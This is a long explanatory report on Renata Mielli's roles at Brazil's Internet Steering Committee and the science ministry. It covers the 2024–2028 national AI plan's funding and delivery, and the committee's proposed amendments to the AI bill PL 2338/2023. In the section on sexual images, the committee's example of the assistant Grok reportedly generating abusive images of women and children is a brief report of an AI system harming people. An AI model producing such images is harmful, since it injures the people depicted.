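# Renata Mielli on Brazilian AI regulation and the national AI plan

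## Who Renata Mielli is and how the Internet Steering Committee works

Renata Mielli is a Brazilian journalist who coordinates the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), in which government, business, civil society and researchers jointly set guidelines for the internet in Brazil. She also advises the head of the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) and chairs the board of NIC.br, the non-profit that carries out the committee's decisions and runs the .br domain. These posts have put her close to Brazil's two main AI efforts, the 2024 national AI plan and the general AI bill (PL 2338/2023), which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies.

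Mielli speaks at different times for the ministry, for the committee and for herself. To tell which, readers need some knowledge of who sits on the committee and how it reaches a public position.

### From media campaigns to the ministry's seat

Mielli graduated in social communication from Faculdade Cásper Líbero in 2003 and is a doctoral student in communication sciences at the University of São Paulo, according to NIC.br's *Renata Mielli*, a short biography. Before 2023 she worked largely in groups campaigning for a more democratic media system. She coordinated the Barão de Itararé Alternative Media Studies Centre from 2010 to 2023 and was general coordinator of the National Forum for the Democratization of Communication from 2016 to 2020. She also sat on the communication commission of the National Council of Human Rights until 2022, having joined in 2015 according to NIC.br, or in 2016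 according to ICEGOV's *Renata Mielli*, a conference biography.

Mielli now sits on the government side of the committee, but before leading it she was involved through civil society. From 2013 to 2020 she belonged to its chamber on digital inclusion, one of the committee's several thematic groups, and later to its chamber on content. From 2016 to 2023 she was also a member of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights organisations that runs its own candidates for the committee. *Eleicoes CGI 2026 Como participar da eleicoes* (2026) is the coalition's guide for voters.

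The news site Congresso em Foco was calling her the committee's coordinator by 9 May 2023. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 19 de junho de 2026* (2026), the minutes of that meeting, shows that she was still coordinator and still represented MCTI. No later report has been found of her leaving any of the three posts, but nothing from December 2026 confirms that she still holds them. The undated biography remains the main evidence for the NIC.br presidency and the adviser's post.

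### Twenty-one seats

Public bodies hold nine of the committee's 21 seats. They are MCTI, the president's chief-of-staff ministry (Casa Civil), the ministries of communications, defence, management, and development, the telecoms agency Anatel, the research funder CNPq, and a council of state secretaries for science. Business has four seats, the third sector (non-profit organisations) has four, and the scientific and technological community has three. The last seat is for a recognised internet expert, currently Demi Getschko. Coalizão Direitos na Rede counts ten government seats, which is correct only if the expert's seat is included. The government is the largest bloc on either count, but it doesn't have a majority.

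Until 2003 the federal government appointed every member. Since then business, the third sector and researchers have elected their eleven representatives, who serve three-year terms without pay. The voters are organisations, which must register and show that they have existed legally for at least two years, represent people across a state or the whole country, and do some work on internet matters. The ballot is not secret. Each third-sector organisation votes for one candidate. The four candidates with the most votes take the seats, and the next four become alternates.

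The latest vote was set for 9 to 13 November 2026, with results due on the 19th. Casa Civil, MCTI and the communications ministry then have to sign the appointments. Mielli told the June meeting that the committee had pledged to complete this in December, within the current members' term, because the presidential election might otherwise cause delays and leave seats empty. The government fills her own seat, so it was not up for election.

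### What the committee can bind

The committee dates from 1995. Its present legal basis is Decree 4.829 of 2003, which CGI.br (2026) cites in a resolution scheduling twelve full meetings for the year.

The committee's firmest power is over the .br domain, where it has an organisation and a budget to carry out its decisions. It sets the guidelines for registering names and allocating IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the network. NIC.br has carried out the committee's decisions since December 2005. NIC.br also manages registration revenue and coordinates six research centres on subjects including network security and web standards.

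Elsewhere the committee mostly recommends. It can commission studies, propose technical standards and coordinate proposals for rules. A 2016 decree under the Marco Civil, Brazil's basic internet law, also gives it a say in the technical parameters for checking net neutrality and the security of personal data. But its notes on bills don't bind deputies, and regulators can ignore its contributions to consultations. In June 2026, when members discussed a note on blocking websites and apps, Mielli suggested stating near the top that the committee does not carry out blocks.

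Advice of this kind can still become law. In 2009, after two years of argument, the committee adopted the principle that only technical and ethical criteria may justify filtering or favouring internet traffic, and net neutrality later became part of the Marco Civil. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, which campaigns for seats on the committee and has reason to think well of it, calls the committee's definition of net neutrality fundamental to its inclusion in the law. It also says the law needed the work of activists, deputies and companies.

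### From a draft to a published note

In 2026 the committee's advisory staff wrote the drafts, and the members argued over them at the monthly full meeting. The note on operating systems went through a fairly thorough process. It covered what the ECA Digital, Brazil's law on protecting children online, would require of systems such as free, open-source ones, which often have no technical means of checking a user's age.

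The members first debated the matter in April and decided that the committee should take a position. An ad hoc group of members and NIC.br technical staff then studied it. A public session followed at the committee's annual Internet Forum, where free-software developers could make their case with the data protection agency, ANPD, present. In June the head of the advisory staff presented a draft. One member asked for a wording change. Another, Nivaldo Cleto, supported publication but thought the age checks were unworkable. Mielli asked whether everyone agreed, and they did.

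The notes on the AI bill met more resistance, according to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 23 de janeiro de 2026* (2026). The committee's AI working group had met only a few times, but it had sketched some text, which the staff used as the basis for a technical note. Henrique Faulhaber, who holds a business seat, objected that the working group had hardly functioned in the past year, that the members had not discussed the details in depth, and that nobody had seen the version the Chamber's rapporteur was preparing. Getschko also warned against haste. Mielli answered that the full committee had been discussing the bill for a year and that the proposals were limited adjustments.

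She then proposed dividing the material. The meeting ended with three notes: one asking Congress for reasonable time to debate, one on the committee's place in the proposed oversight system, and one on the substance of the bill. Some members had left by the afternoon, so Mielli suggested sending the texts to the members' mailing list for a final review by the following Monday, and nobody present objected.

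Coalizão Direitos na Rede describes the committee as one that builds consensus slowly and avoids hurried votes. The January meeting only partly fits that description, because the committee didn't vote but did move quickly. Consensus meant that no one still objected at the end, though Faulhaber had spoken against the detailed note that same day. Readers can safely attribute a position in a CGI.br note to the committee, but not to each of its 21 members.

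The committee can take years to reach a position. It set up a working group on platform regulation in 2021 and closed a public consultation on the subject in July 2023. On 17 September 2026, it published 46 guidelines for regulating social networks, according to Brasil de Fato's *Comitê Gestor da Internet publica diretriz para regular redes sociais* (2026).

### One person, two roles

Mielli's double role comes from the 2003 decree, which makes the ministry's representative the committee's coordinator. Whoever holds that seat speaks for the ministry and also chairs the committee.

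Mielli separated her roles most clearly at the same January meeting. The Senate was considering a reform of the Civil Code that would add a book on "digital civil law". Before giving her opinion, Mielli said that she was speaking neither for CGI.br nor for MCTI. She then argued that adding the adjective "digital" to legal terms has consequences nobody can foresee. New definitions might clash with existing laws, or with terms whose meaning is settled or still in dispute, such as "platform" and "application provider". Speaking as chair again, she asked the committee to consider whether the Code needed such a book at all, and warned that the Senate's timetable left little time. The committee took no position on the book that day, but ordered a comparison with existing laws and more expert hearings.

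Disclaimers of this sort are common at the committee's table. Two visitors from the competition authority, Cade, made one later in the same meeting.

At other times her roles are harder to separate. During the discussion of the AI bill, Mielli told members that MCTI was planning a centre for algorithmic transparency, which was still under internal debate, and that AI centres funded by CGI.br would certainly be involved. She made clear that this was the ministry's plan, but she was presenting it while chairing the committee that had funded some of the likely partners. In the dispute with Faulhaber, she argued for one side while chairing the meeting, then framed the proposals it settled on.

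Mielli chairs the election commission, which checks voters' credentials, validates candidacies and announces results, as Bucco (2026) reports in *Governo publica regras para eleições de 2026 do CGI.br*. A government representative therefore oversees the election of the committee's non-government members, and her former coalition is among the groups with candidates. The rules limit her power as chair. Any decision needs the support of two-thirds of the commission's seven members, appeals go to the full committee, and committee members standing for election may not take part in decisions about it.

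No published criticism of Mielli's double role has turned up, nor any reply from her. Civil society has sought other reforms. The 2023 programme *Plataforma em defesa dos direitos digitais* called for more diversity, transparency and participation in the committee. A critic could reasonably say that a minister's adviser should not set the agenda of a body that advises on the minister's own subjects. The best available answer is that the minutes record disagreement with the chair by name and leave the final text to the members. Someone other than Mielli can also preside. Luanna Roncaratti did so at the start of the April meeting, while Mielli took part remotely in one item, according to CGI.br's *Ata Reuniao 24 04 2026* (2026). However, Roncaratti also holds a government seat.

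### The model abroad

The committee is Brazil's best-known example of multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part in making rules. It has also promoted the idea internationally. On 29 and 30 April 2024 it hosted NETmundial+10 in São Paulo, ten years after the first NETmundial in the same city. The closing statement contains the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, which give principles and practical steps for running multistakeholder processes, including taking account of unequal power between participants.

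Brazil also held the presidency of the G20 in 2024, and AI was one of the priorities of its working group on the digital economy. No statement by Mielli has been found on AI at NETmundial+10, on the multistakeholder model at the G20, or on the UN's global dialogue on AI governance. The UN dialogue's first session, in July 2026, brought together governments, companies, academia and civil society, according to TeleSíntese's *ONU inicia diálogo global sobre governança da IA* (2026).

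Her views on the model are easier to find in Brazil. In June 2026 she said that ANPD, by consulting the committee before making policy, was recognising the role the 2003 decree gives the committee. At the same meeting she backed a proposal to include all sectors in a panel selecting research groups, which the head of the advisory staff had thought unnecessary. She also reported that governments at ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, wanted good practices for blocking sites without fragmenting the network.

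Critics of multistakeholder forums often object that members with equal seats can't participate equally, because a large company can pay people to follow every meeting and a small association cannot. The committee's own election gives this objection some support. A voting organisation has to submit up to ten documents, and in June Marcelo Fornazin, who represents researchers, complained that registration coincided with the July university holidays and that the campaign was shorter than before. The members extended registration to 10 August. The committee also pays for organisers and invited speakers to attend its Internet Forum. These measures make it easier to take part, but they do little to help a small association prepare a position on a long technical bill.

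The other objection is that these forums lack authority, and the committee's record on this in 2026 is mixed. ANPD came to the session on operating systems, and Rafael Evangelista, another researchers' representative, thought the agency had taken the concern into account. The agency and the committee also recently renewed their formal cooperation agreement. The committee had less to respond to in Congress, where in January it was commenting on the Senate's version of the AI bill because the Chamber's rapporteur had not yet released his own.

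## The national AI plan: how it was made, what it funds and what has been delivered

The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan 2024–2028 (PBIA) is the federal government's main spending programme for AI. Planned investment is R$23 billion over five years, for projects ranging from a supercomputer to software that tracks school attendance. MCTI coordinates the plan, so Mielli is involved through her job at the ministry, not through the committee.

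### From the president's request to the final text

On 7 March 2024 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked the National Council for Science and Technology, a body of ministers, researchers and business representatives, to draw up a national AI plan. Lula wanted AI to improve Brazilians' lives and follow ethical, non-discriminatory principles, according to the final text, the *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025), by the science ministry (MCTI) and CGEE, a research centre that supported the ministry's work.

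The drafting took about four months. *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a ministry slide presentation by Hugo Valadares from August 2025, lists six workshops with 300 participants and 117 institutions, and more than 30 meetings with individual organisations. Council members also sent in 22 documents containing 289 proposals. The slides don't show how many of the proposals the drafters accepted.

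Luciana Santos, the science minister, took a late draft to the council on 23 July. The minutes, MCTI's *Ata da Reunião Ordinária do Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia* (2024), record mostly praise, but several people wanted changes. Emmanuel Tourinho, speaking for the heads of the federal universities, asked for the plan to cover the workers AI depends on, whose work is increasingly insecure. The planning ministry wanted realistic actions with budget details. Two members saw no need for new governing bodies when the council already existed.

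The draft had 62 long-term actions, and the final text has 54. The part on regulation went from seven actions to five, and its title changed from "Regulation and Governance" to "Support for the Regulatory and Governance Process". The new title is more modest, which makes sense because Congress was already working on the AI bill. The draft also highlighted regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, but none of the five remaining actions sets one up.

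The council's approval is usually dated to 29 July 2024 and the public launch to 30 July. These dates are consistent with Correio Braziliense (2024), which on 3 August described the announcement as a few days old. The final text followed in 2025 and is usually dated to June.

### Mielli's documented part

The final text lists "Renata Vicentini Mielli", special adviser to the minister, among the 15 people in its operational support working group. The others include the ministry's executive secretary, its secretary for digital transformation, three CGEE staff and eight ministry technicians. According to the text, a working group led by the executive secretariat coordinated the drafting, and one of its members was a special adviser to the minister.

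Mielli therefore belonged to the team that ran the drafting. The plan doesn't credit any action to her, and she isn't on the attendance list for the council meeting of 23 July, so these documents don't establish that she was the plan's author. Santos explains the plan in the Correio Braziliense interview. CGI.br is also not among the 15 other institutions the plan lists as participants.

### Where the R$23 billion goes

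The plan divides its long-term actions into five "axes" and adds a group of short-term projects, mostly in health and education.

| Part of the plan | Planned sum, 2024–2028 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term projects | R$435 million | 2% |
| 1. Infrastructure and AI development | R$5.79 billion | 25% |
| 2. Public awareness, training and skills | R$1.15 billion | 5% |
| 3. AI in public services | R$1.76 billion | 8% |
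| 4. AI for business innovation | R$13.79 billion | 60% |
| 5. Regulation and governance | R$103 million | 0.4% |

Business gets the most money, with R$9.4 billion for using AI to address the challenges of Brazilian industry and R$4.4 billion for companies that supply AI, including startups and data centres, according to Valadares's slides. The largest item under infrastructure is the supercomputer. It is allocated R$1.8 billion, all from the national science fund, according to an April 2025 breakdown on gov.br, the government's website. International partnerships to develop supercomputer parts and AI chips get another R$765 million.

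Only part of the R$23 billion is public spending. Loans make up R$12.72 billion, more than half, and borrowers will have to repay them. The science fund provides R$5.57 billion in grants, the ordinary federal budget R$2.9 billion and private companies R$1.06 billion. State-owned companies and other sources supply the rest. The federal budget figure is a projection, because the money has to be confirmed every year.

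Regulation and governance get about R$1 in every R$223. The supercomputer was to cost 17 times as much. Guides and research networks are much cheaper than computers, so this difference doesn't prove neglect. But none of the five actions funds enforcement of an AI law, so a regulator would need other funding.

### The supercomputer

The plan promised one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. In August 2024 Santos told Correio Braziliense that this would be Santos Dumont, the supercomputer already at the National Scientific Computing Laboratory (LNCC) in Petrópolis, and that investment would lift it into the top five within five years. According to Valadares, an upgrade in November 2024 brought it to 107th in the Top500 world ranking.

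The project then changed several times. On 12 August 2026, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reported that Lula intended to buy two supercomputers, one American and one Chinese. Eight days later he announced a single supercomputer, costing about R$1 billion, for a technology park in Macaíba, near Natal in the north-east. LNCC would remain in technical charge. At least another R$1.3 billion would go to advanced computing and chips, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026). LatinNews' *Brazil's gov't to invest in supercomputer project* (2026) reported that the aim was now a place in the top ten.

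The planned capacity is 7,200 petaflops, according to Correio da Manhã (2026). One petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. Brazil's whole public research network has about 6.2 petaflops, according to the plan. The two figures may not be comparable, because manufacturers often rate AI machines on simpler, less precise calculations.

Brazil has not yet chosen a supplier for the supercomputer. Bids were due on 8 October 2026, but the foundation running the purchase moved the bidding session to 4 November, after the presidential run-off (Queiroz, 2026, *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*). On 29 October it cancelled that session too, to settle the technical specifications. Once it publishes the new terms, bidders must again have 35 working days. That probably pushes the choice into 2027 (Queiroz, 2026, *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da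 IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*). The supplier could then take up to 520 days to deliver, so researchers might have to wait until 2028 or 2029.

Queiroz compared the tender documents and found that, besides the scheduling problem, one requires the winner to guarantee 10% of the contract's value and another only 5%, a difference of about R$48 million. In the scoring, price originally counted for 30% and technical quality for 70%, but price now counts for 10% and production in Brazil for 20%. This rewards companies for manufacturing in the country, but the AI chips could still be foreign designs under foreign control.

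The documents have a similar gap for the period before the machine is ready. The supplier must offer some computing capacity in the meantime, and may do so remotely, but the documents don't clearly require that capacity to be in Brazil. This is a serious omission for a project that the government justifies by the need to depend less on foreign infrastructure.

One smaller part of the computing programme moved forward on 1 December 2026, when the ministry certified CESAR, an institution in Recife, as a national supercomputing centre and brought it into the public research network, according to *MCTI certifica CESAR como Centro Nacional de Supercomputação* (Moraes, 2026).

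### Portuguese-language models and the government cloud

The plan would pay to prepare Brazilian datasets and would support large language models specialised in Portuguese. The stated aim is to rely less on foreign models and to reflect Brazil's diversity. This work and a national set of AI software are both part of a R$1.4 billion programme. In August 2025 Valadares still listed the language models among the actions to launch later that year, once the science fund's annual investment plan was approved. A year later the government announced a partnership with China to develop new models, according to InfoMoney's *Brasil terá supercomputador entre os 10 maiores do mundo* (2026). Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador* reported that two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and iFlytek, were partners in the wider August package.

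The "sovereign cloud" would store sensitive government data in Brazil, on systems that only public bodies or public companies manage. In the plan's foreword, Santos calls it one of the most emblematic projects. It is part of a R$1.27 billion programme for national data infrastructure. At the July 2024 council meeting, Sandra Goulart Almeida, of the Federal University of Minas Gerais, wanted the cloud to serve every field connected with AI, not just public services. The final text keeps it under public services.

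Lula's announcement in August 2026 included a "Brazilian Cloud". A cooperation agreement from the management ministry (MGI) that month, *Acordo de Cooperação Técnica* (2026), commits its parties to developing a national cloud service that runs on Brazilian territory. It also requires them to draw up a work plan, which suggests that the project was at an early stage two years after the AI plan's launch.

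### The algorithmic transparency centre

Action 51 of the plan creates a national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI. The centre would study the risks, security and transparency of AI systems and make them easier to audit. A R$40.5 million programme covers both the centre and a series of guides to responsible AI.

The centre started slowly. Valadares's slides from August 2025 present it as a highlight of the regulation axis, but do not list it among the things already delivered or those due to start in the second half of the year. The design was still unsettled when Mielli raised the centre at the committee's January 2026 meeting. According to CGI.br's minutes, she thought the council of experts provided for in the AI bill should have a leading role in the arrangement, though she considered the discussion to be at an early stage.

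Laura Schertel, a guest at the meeting from the teaching and research institute IDP, called the centre indispensable and urgent, and suggested writing it into the AI bill. This would give it a basis in law, which a government plan cannot do, but the centre would then have to wait for Congress to pass the bill.

In August 2026 Lula's package included the "implementation of a structure focused on algorithmic transparency", according to Convergencialatina's *Lula announces supercomputer installation in Rio Grande do Norte* (2026). This is presumably the same project. It now had the president's public backing, but the government still described it as future work.

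### What the ministry delivered and what the Senate criticised

According to Valadares, the ministry had delivered or started 31% of the plan's actions by August 2025 and meant to launch another 48% by the end of the year. "Delivered or started" is a generous category because it counts a project that has barely begun the same as a finished one.

Lending progressed fastest. The federal innovation agency Finep and the science fund had paid out R$5.7 billion in loans for 787 AI projects, about 45% of the lending planned up to 2028. The ministry had also supported seven national AI research institutes, against a target of four, and opened an observatory that collects data on AI in Brazil. The first national AI olympiad attracted 716,000 students.

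Government departments had more left to do. They had trained 12,000 of the 115,000 civil servants they intended to train in AI by 2026, although the slide's figure is from May 2024, so the number was probably higher by the time of the presentation. Finep was supporting 25 AI projects for public bodies with R$74.7 million and had paid out a little over half of it.

In December 2025 the Senate's science committee published a less favourable assessment, Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025). The committee used official documents and public hearings to assess the plan together with the 2021 national AI strategy. It found that eight of the nine criteria were partly met and one, risk management, was insufficiently met. Marcos Pontes, the senator responsible for the report, was science minister when the ministry issued the 2021 strategy, so he was partly reviewing his own work. The report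 doesn't give the government's total spending or measure the plan's effects on the public.

The senators' main complaint is that nobody can properly check progress. They found no quantified targets with deadlines and no starting figures to compare results with. The published plan largely supports this complaint. Every long-term action is supposed to have a measurable goal, but the list of actions gives only a "challenge" and some "expected impacts". The ministry's slides do cite numerical targets, such as those for research institutes and civil servants, so the ministry evidently had some targets but left them out of the document that the public would use to hold it to account.

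The evaluation found no public dashboard linking spending to results, and no clear list of the budget lines that belong to the plan. The ministry could cite a new AI programme within the science fund, which makes that part of the funding easier to follow, but not the loans, the ordinary budget or the money from companies.

The senators also wanted a permanent interministerial body to coordinate AI policy, and a formal division of responsibilities. The government had already partly met this request in 2025 by setting up a working group of 15 ministries and agencies, led by MCTI, to monitor the plan, propose changes and report every year. But the group belongs to CIT Digital, an interministerial committee that the plan describes as consultative. That supports the senators' worry that the coordinators can advise other ministries but not overrule them.

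Risk management received a low mark because there is no systematic method for handling risks and there are no contingency plans for critical failures. The Senate recommended new rules on auditing algorithms and assessing their impact. The transparency centre could supply some of the expertise for these audits and assessments once it opens.

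## The AI bill: how it works and what Mielli and the committee want changed

The AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would create duties to check AI systems for risks and explain their decisions. The national plan funds AI projects but doesn't impose these duties. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments and a deal between the party blocs, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The Chamber of Deputies can still rewrite it.

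### How the Senate text works

The bill regulates AI according to its uses. The greater the risk to people and their rights, the more obligations a company has. Under Article 12, companies can choose to assess a system's level of risk before selling or using it, and those that do can gain advantages, such as priority in later conformity checks.

Article 13 bans AI uses that pose excessive risk. These include manipulating people into harmful behaviour, judging someone's personality or past to predict whether they will commit a crime, and producing child sexual abuse material. Public bodies may not make "illegitimate or disproportionate" use of a universal score of people's social behaviour to decide who gets services. The article also bans live facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places, with four exceptions.

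Article 14 lists high-risk uses, which are legal but carry extra duties. Examples are deciding who can receive essential services and judging the credibility of evidence in an investigation. People affected by a high-risk system can ask for an explanation and argue that a generalisation about them is wrong. Other systems that are not generative or general-purpose AI have few obligations. Their operators must tell people that they are dealing with AI, protect personal data and not discriminate.

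Small firms would get lighter rules even for high-risk systems. Regulators would give them special deadlines and simpler procedures for explaining decisions, and would set separate criteria for startups and small businesses that develop Brazilian technology. Some research and public-interest projects would also get simplified rules. The bill leaves most of the detail to regulators, so a small firm can't yet work out what the law would cost it.

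Sector regulators would enforce the law in their own fields as members of a national system called the SIA. The data protection agency, ANPD, would coordinate them. Fines could reach R$50 million, according to The Rio Times.

### A bank's credit score under both versions

Suppose a bank uses machine learning to score loan applicants and turns down someone from a poor neighbourhood. Under the Senate text, the bank could have launched the system without assessing its risk. Article 14 doesn't list credit scoring. It does list essential private services, and someone could argue that a loan is one, but CGI.br treats credit scoring as left out in its technical note on the bill. On that reading, the bank would have only the basic duties. Brazil's data protection law already lets people request a review of fully automated decisions about their credit profile, so the applicant would have some recourse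 outside the AI bill.

Under the committee's proposal, the bank would first have to assess the system, which could be as simple as comparing it with the lists in the law, perhaps using a regulator's template. Credit scoring would fall under a new item, which covers scores that AI plays a decisive part in producing. The applicant could then ask for the reasons and argue that their postcode is a poor guide to whether they will repay. If the AI had only done a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents, the system would not count as high risk.

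The committee's reason is that credit bureaus score the whole population and the scores affect mortgages, insurance and even hiring. Data on where people live can also lead to racial discrimination. The note cites a model from the credit bureau Serasa that put people in groups such as "undisciplined consumers" and "ageing on the periphery". This example comes from a 2017 publication, so it is weak evidence of how lenders score people now, but the concern about location data doesn't depend on it.

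### The committee's other changes

The committee published the note in early 2026. It wants "may" in Article 12 changed to "must", which would make the risk assessment mandatory. A risk-based law gives companies part of the regulator's work by requiring them to identify and manage their own risks. CGI.br considers it contradictory to give them this work and then make the assessment optional, when its result determines which duties apply and whether the system is legal. Regulators could simplify the assessment for smaller firms and low-impact systems.

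The note also defends the regulators' power to add new high-risk uses, since Congress can't foresee every application. That power makes the law less predictable for companies, so the committee wants regulators to consult the public, analyse the impact of each addition, follow criteria fixed in law and give companies time to adapt.

Article 77 would prevent regulators from using this power on content moderation, because it leaves the subject to a separate law. The committee wants to delete the article, arguing that moderation systems can harm freedom of expression and that excluding them contradicts the bill's principles. Regulators would still have to coordinate with the Marco Civil and any future law on platforms.

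This change would be difficult to get through Congress. The Senate's rapporteur had deliberately removed almost everything that could be read as a mandate to regulate social media, according to the law firm Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024). The opposition still saw the remaining language on "information integrity" as a loophole. Deleting Article 77 would probably restart that dispute.

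**Sexual images.** The Senate text bans systems meant to produce sexual abuse material involving children, but has no equivalent ban for adults. The committee would add a ban on systems meant to make or spread nude or sexual images of people without their express consent. Its main reason is that women make up more than 90% of the targets of sexual deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or altered images of real people.

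A ban based on a system's purpose might not cover harmful uses that its developers didn't intend. The committee's example is Grok, the AI assistant on Elon Musk's platform X. In January 2026 Grok faced accusations of generating abusive images of women and children on a large scale, which its developers hadn't designed it to do. The committee proposes letting regulators ban a system if its developer repeatedly fails to prevent prohibited uses. This would be a severe penalty for a general-purpose assistant with many harmless uses, but regulators would first have to prove the failures in formal proceedings.

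**Facial recognition.** The committee would delete all four exceptions to the ban on live identification. They cover:

- criminal investigations authorised by a judge;
- searches for missing people and crime victims, and serious threats to life;
- crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison;
- recapturing fugitives and carrying out court orders.

The committee argues that such uses can't be occasional, because cameras have to scan everyone who passes to find one person. It cites a count of 495 active public-security projects in December 2025, potentially covering 87 million people. In Buenos Aires, officials used a system meant to find about 40,000 fugitives to obtain information on some 10 million people. The committee also warns of wrongful arrests and of lower accuracy that leads to racial and gender bias.

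The argument is strongest for crimes in progress, which police can't predict. It is weaker for fugitives, because police could turn on recognition for a limited time after a judge orders an arrest. They would still scan everyone else during that time, though.

The proposal would still let regulators create new exceptions to the ban for public security, prosecution and missing people, after public consultation and under a specific law. These categories are at least as broad as the ones the committee wants to delete. The difference is the safeguards, which include human review and an auditable record.

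The Senate text bans predicting crimes from people's characteristics, but also lists profile-based crime prediction as high risk, which would make it legal. The committee wants crime prediction removed from the high-risk list. It also wants to delete the words "illegitimate or disproportionate" from the provision on social scoring by public bodies, because it thinks a universal score for access to services can never be legitimate.

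On copyright, the committee mainly wants Congress to keep what the Senate passed. It accepts that more detailed rules could come later, but says an AI law should at least establish basic rights and duties. It doesn't propose new wording or a method for calculating payments.

### The debate on 23 January 2026

The committee's staff wanted to move quickly because they expected a vote in February. The government and the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, were trying to link the bill to Redata, a tax regime for data centres whose temporary legal basis would expire on 25 February. According to CGI.br's minutes, the staff thought detailed recommendations would get them a better hearing from Ribeiro and other deputies.

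Mielli supported a detailed note. She also wanted to repeal Article 77 and include general comments on copyright. She thought defining deepfakes in the bill would be a chance to alert the public to the need for transparency about synthetic content. The published note distinguishes deepfakes from the bill's broader category of synthetic content but doesn't propose a definition.

Henrique Faulhaber opposed a detailed note while Ribeiro's text was unknown, adding that the text might not contain the specific uses the note discussed. Mielli replied that the Senate text was public and was the only basis for debate, though the Chamber would inevitably change it. Faulhaber did support the separate note on timing, in which Mielli wanted to ask for a minimum period between the release of Ribeiro's report and the vote.

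Demi Getschko raised a more fundamental objection, saying the committee had built its reputation on decisions of principle. He recalled that it wrote its ten principles for the internet only after the network had been in wide use in Brazil for 20 years. He wanted more attention to people who use AI to commit crimes, and less haste over technical details.

Mielli replied that the proposals were aimed at users who break rules, not at the technology. That is true of some of them, but the Grok proposal would allow a ban on a whole system because of its developer's failures, so Getschko's concern applies to at least part of the note.

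Later events partly supported Faulhaber, because the February vote didn't happen and the committee had more time than its staff expected. Cristiano Flôres, another business representative, had doubted at the meeting that Congress would vote before the elections. But later events also supported Mielli's argument for using the Senate text, because Ribeiro still hadn't finished his report in June.

### ANPD or a council of ministries

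The government sets out its position on oversight in its own bill, PL 6237/2025. In Brazil, only the president can propose certain laws on how the federal government is organised, and this bill is meant to prevent a legal challenge on those grounds.

The Senate text makes ANPD the highest regulatory authority, but the government would put a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence, made up of ministries and ANPD, above it. ANPD would still issue general rules and would have full powers over activities that have no regulator. The government also added "development" to the system's name to give regulation a more strategic role.

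The council could make it easier to coordinate regulation with industrial policy, and ministers would find it harder to ignore than an agency. But ministries buy, fund and promote AI, so they would be supervising a technology they have an interest in expanding. The council's priorities could also change with each government. With ANPD in charge, oversight would be further from day-to-day politics and would build on the agency's experience with personal data. But ANPD might lack the authority to settle disputes with older regulators or the staff to deal with so many sectors.

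I found no statement by Mielli on which design is better. In its note, the committee welcomes ANPD's role as coordinator in the Senate text, but this is a collective position.

Mielli's recorded view concerns a seat for the committee on CRIA, an advisory council that both bills would create. She told the January meeting that the seat was especially important and should feature more prominently in the committee's position. The staff argued that the committee could contribute data on AI in Brazil, training programmes and long experience of writing guidelines. The seat would let the committee advise regulators regularly, but CRIA couldn't overrule them.

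### Industry's objections

In November 2024, before the Senate passed the bill, the rapporteur removed worker protections, including provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' part in writing impact reports, at the request of the National Confederation of Industries, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. The research organisation objected that such changes were diluting the bill.

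At the January meeting, Faulhaber wanted the committee to study how companies use AI, so that the law would not restrict innovation too much. Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil, a guest who had contributed proposals to the bill, replied that the bill already had flexible rules for smaller firms and support for new entrants. Regulators would also consider a company's good practices when deciding penalties. These provisions would help small Brazilian firms more than large ones, and depend on rules that regulators have yet to write.

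Both sides can cite legal uncertainty in their favor. FIEMG (2025), a study by the Minas Gerais industry federation, blames the uncertainty on the lack of a specific AI law and calls for clear rules that protect rights without holding back innovation. The federation therefore has reason to want a law, but perhaps not one that leaves so much to regulators.

Copyright has caused the sharpest conflict. The bill would make companies pay rights holders for using protected works to train commercial AI. Before the Senate vote, industry groups including the software association ABES said these requirements "could make AI development in Brazil unfeasible", according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Some senators proposed letting companies train on online content without paying, but the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, rejected their amendments.

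Creators reply that AI companies make money from their work. In Transparência Brasil's *Open letter*, civil society groups call for fair payment, transparency about which works companies use, and some control for creators. The singer Marisa Monte, who campaigned for the copyright rules, welcomed the Senate vote but expected more work in the Chamber, according to CISAC's *Creators Celebrate Brazil's Senate Approval of AI Bill*. Neither side's argument settles whether developers would leave Brazil, which would depend largely on the price of licences and on whether the rules also covered models trained abroad.

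Another possible objection is that the bill copies the EU's AI Act, though no statement of this by a named industry body has turned up. Both rank uses by risk, but the Rio Times describes the Brazilian copyright rules as stricter than the EU's, and the Senate text is looser on risk assessment. The committee points out that EU law requires providers to document their assessment if they consider a system in a listed high-risk category not to be high-risk, while Article 12 of the Senate text makes even a first assessment optional.

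### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. In May the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee with Luísa Canziani as chair and Ribeiro as rapporteur, Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança* reported. The committee held a seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November 2025. *Brazil's AI Bill Would Let Rightsholders Block Training Data*, a post on the music blog Interspace Music, later reported that the committee had not met since November.

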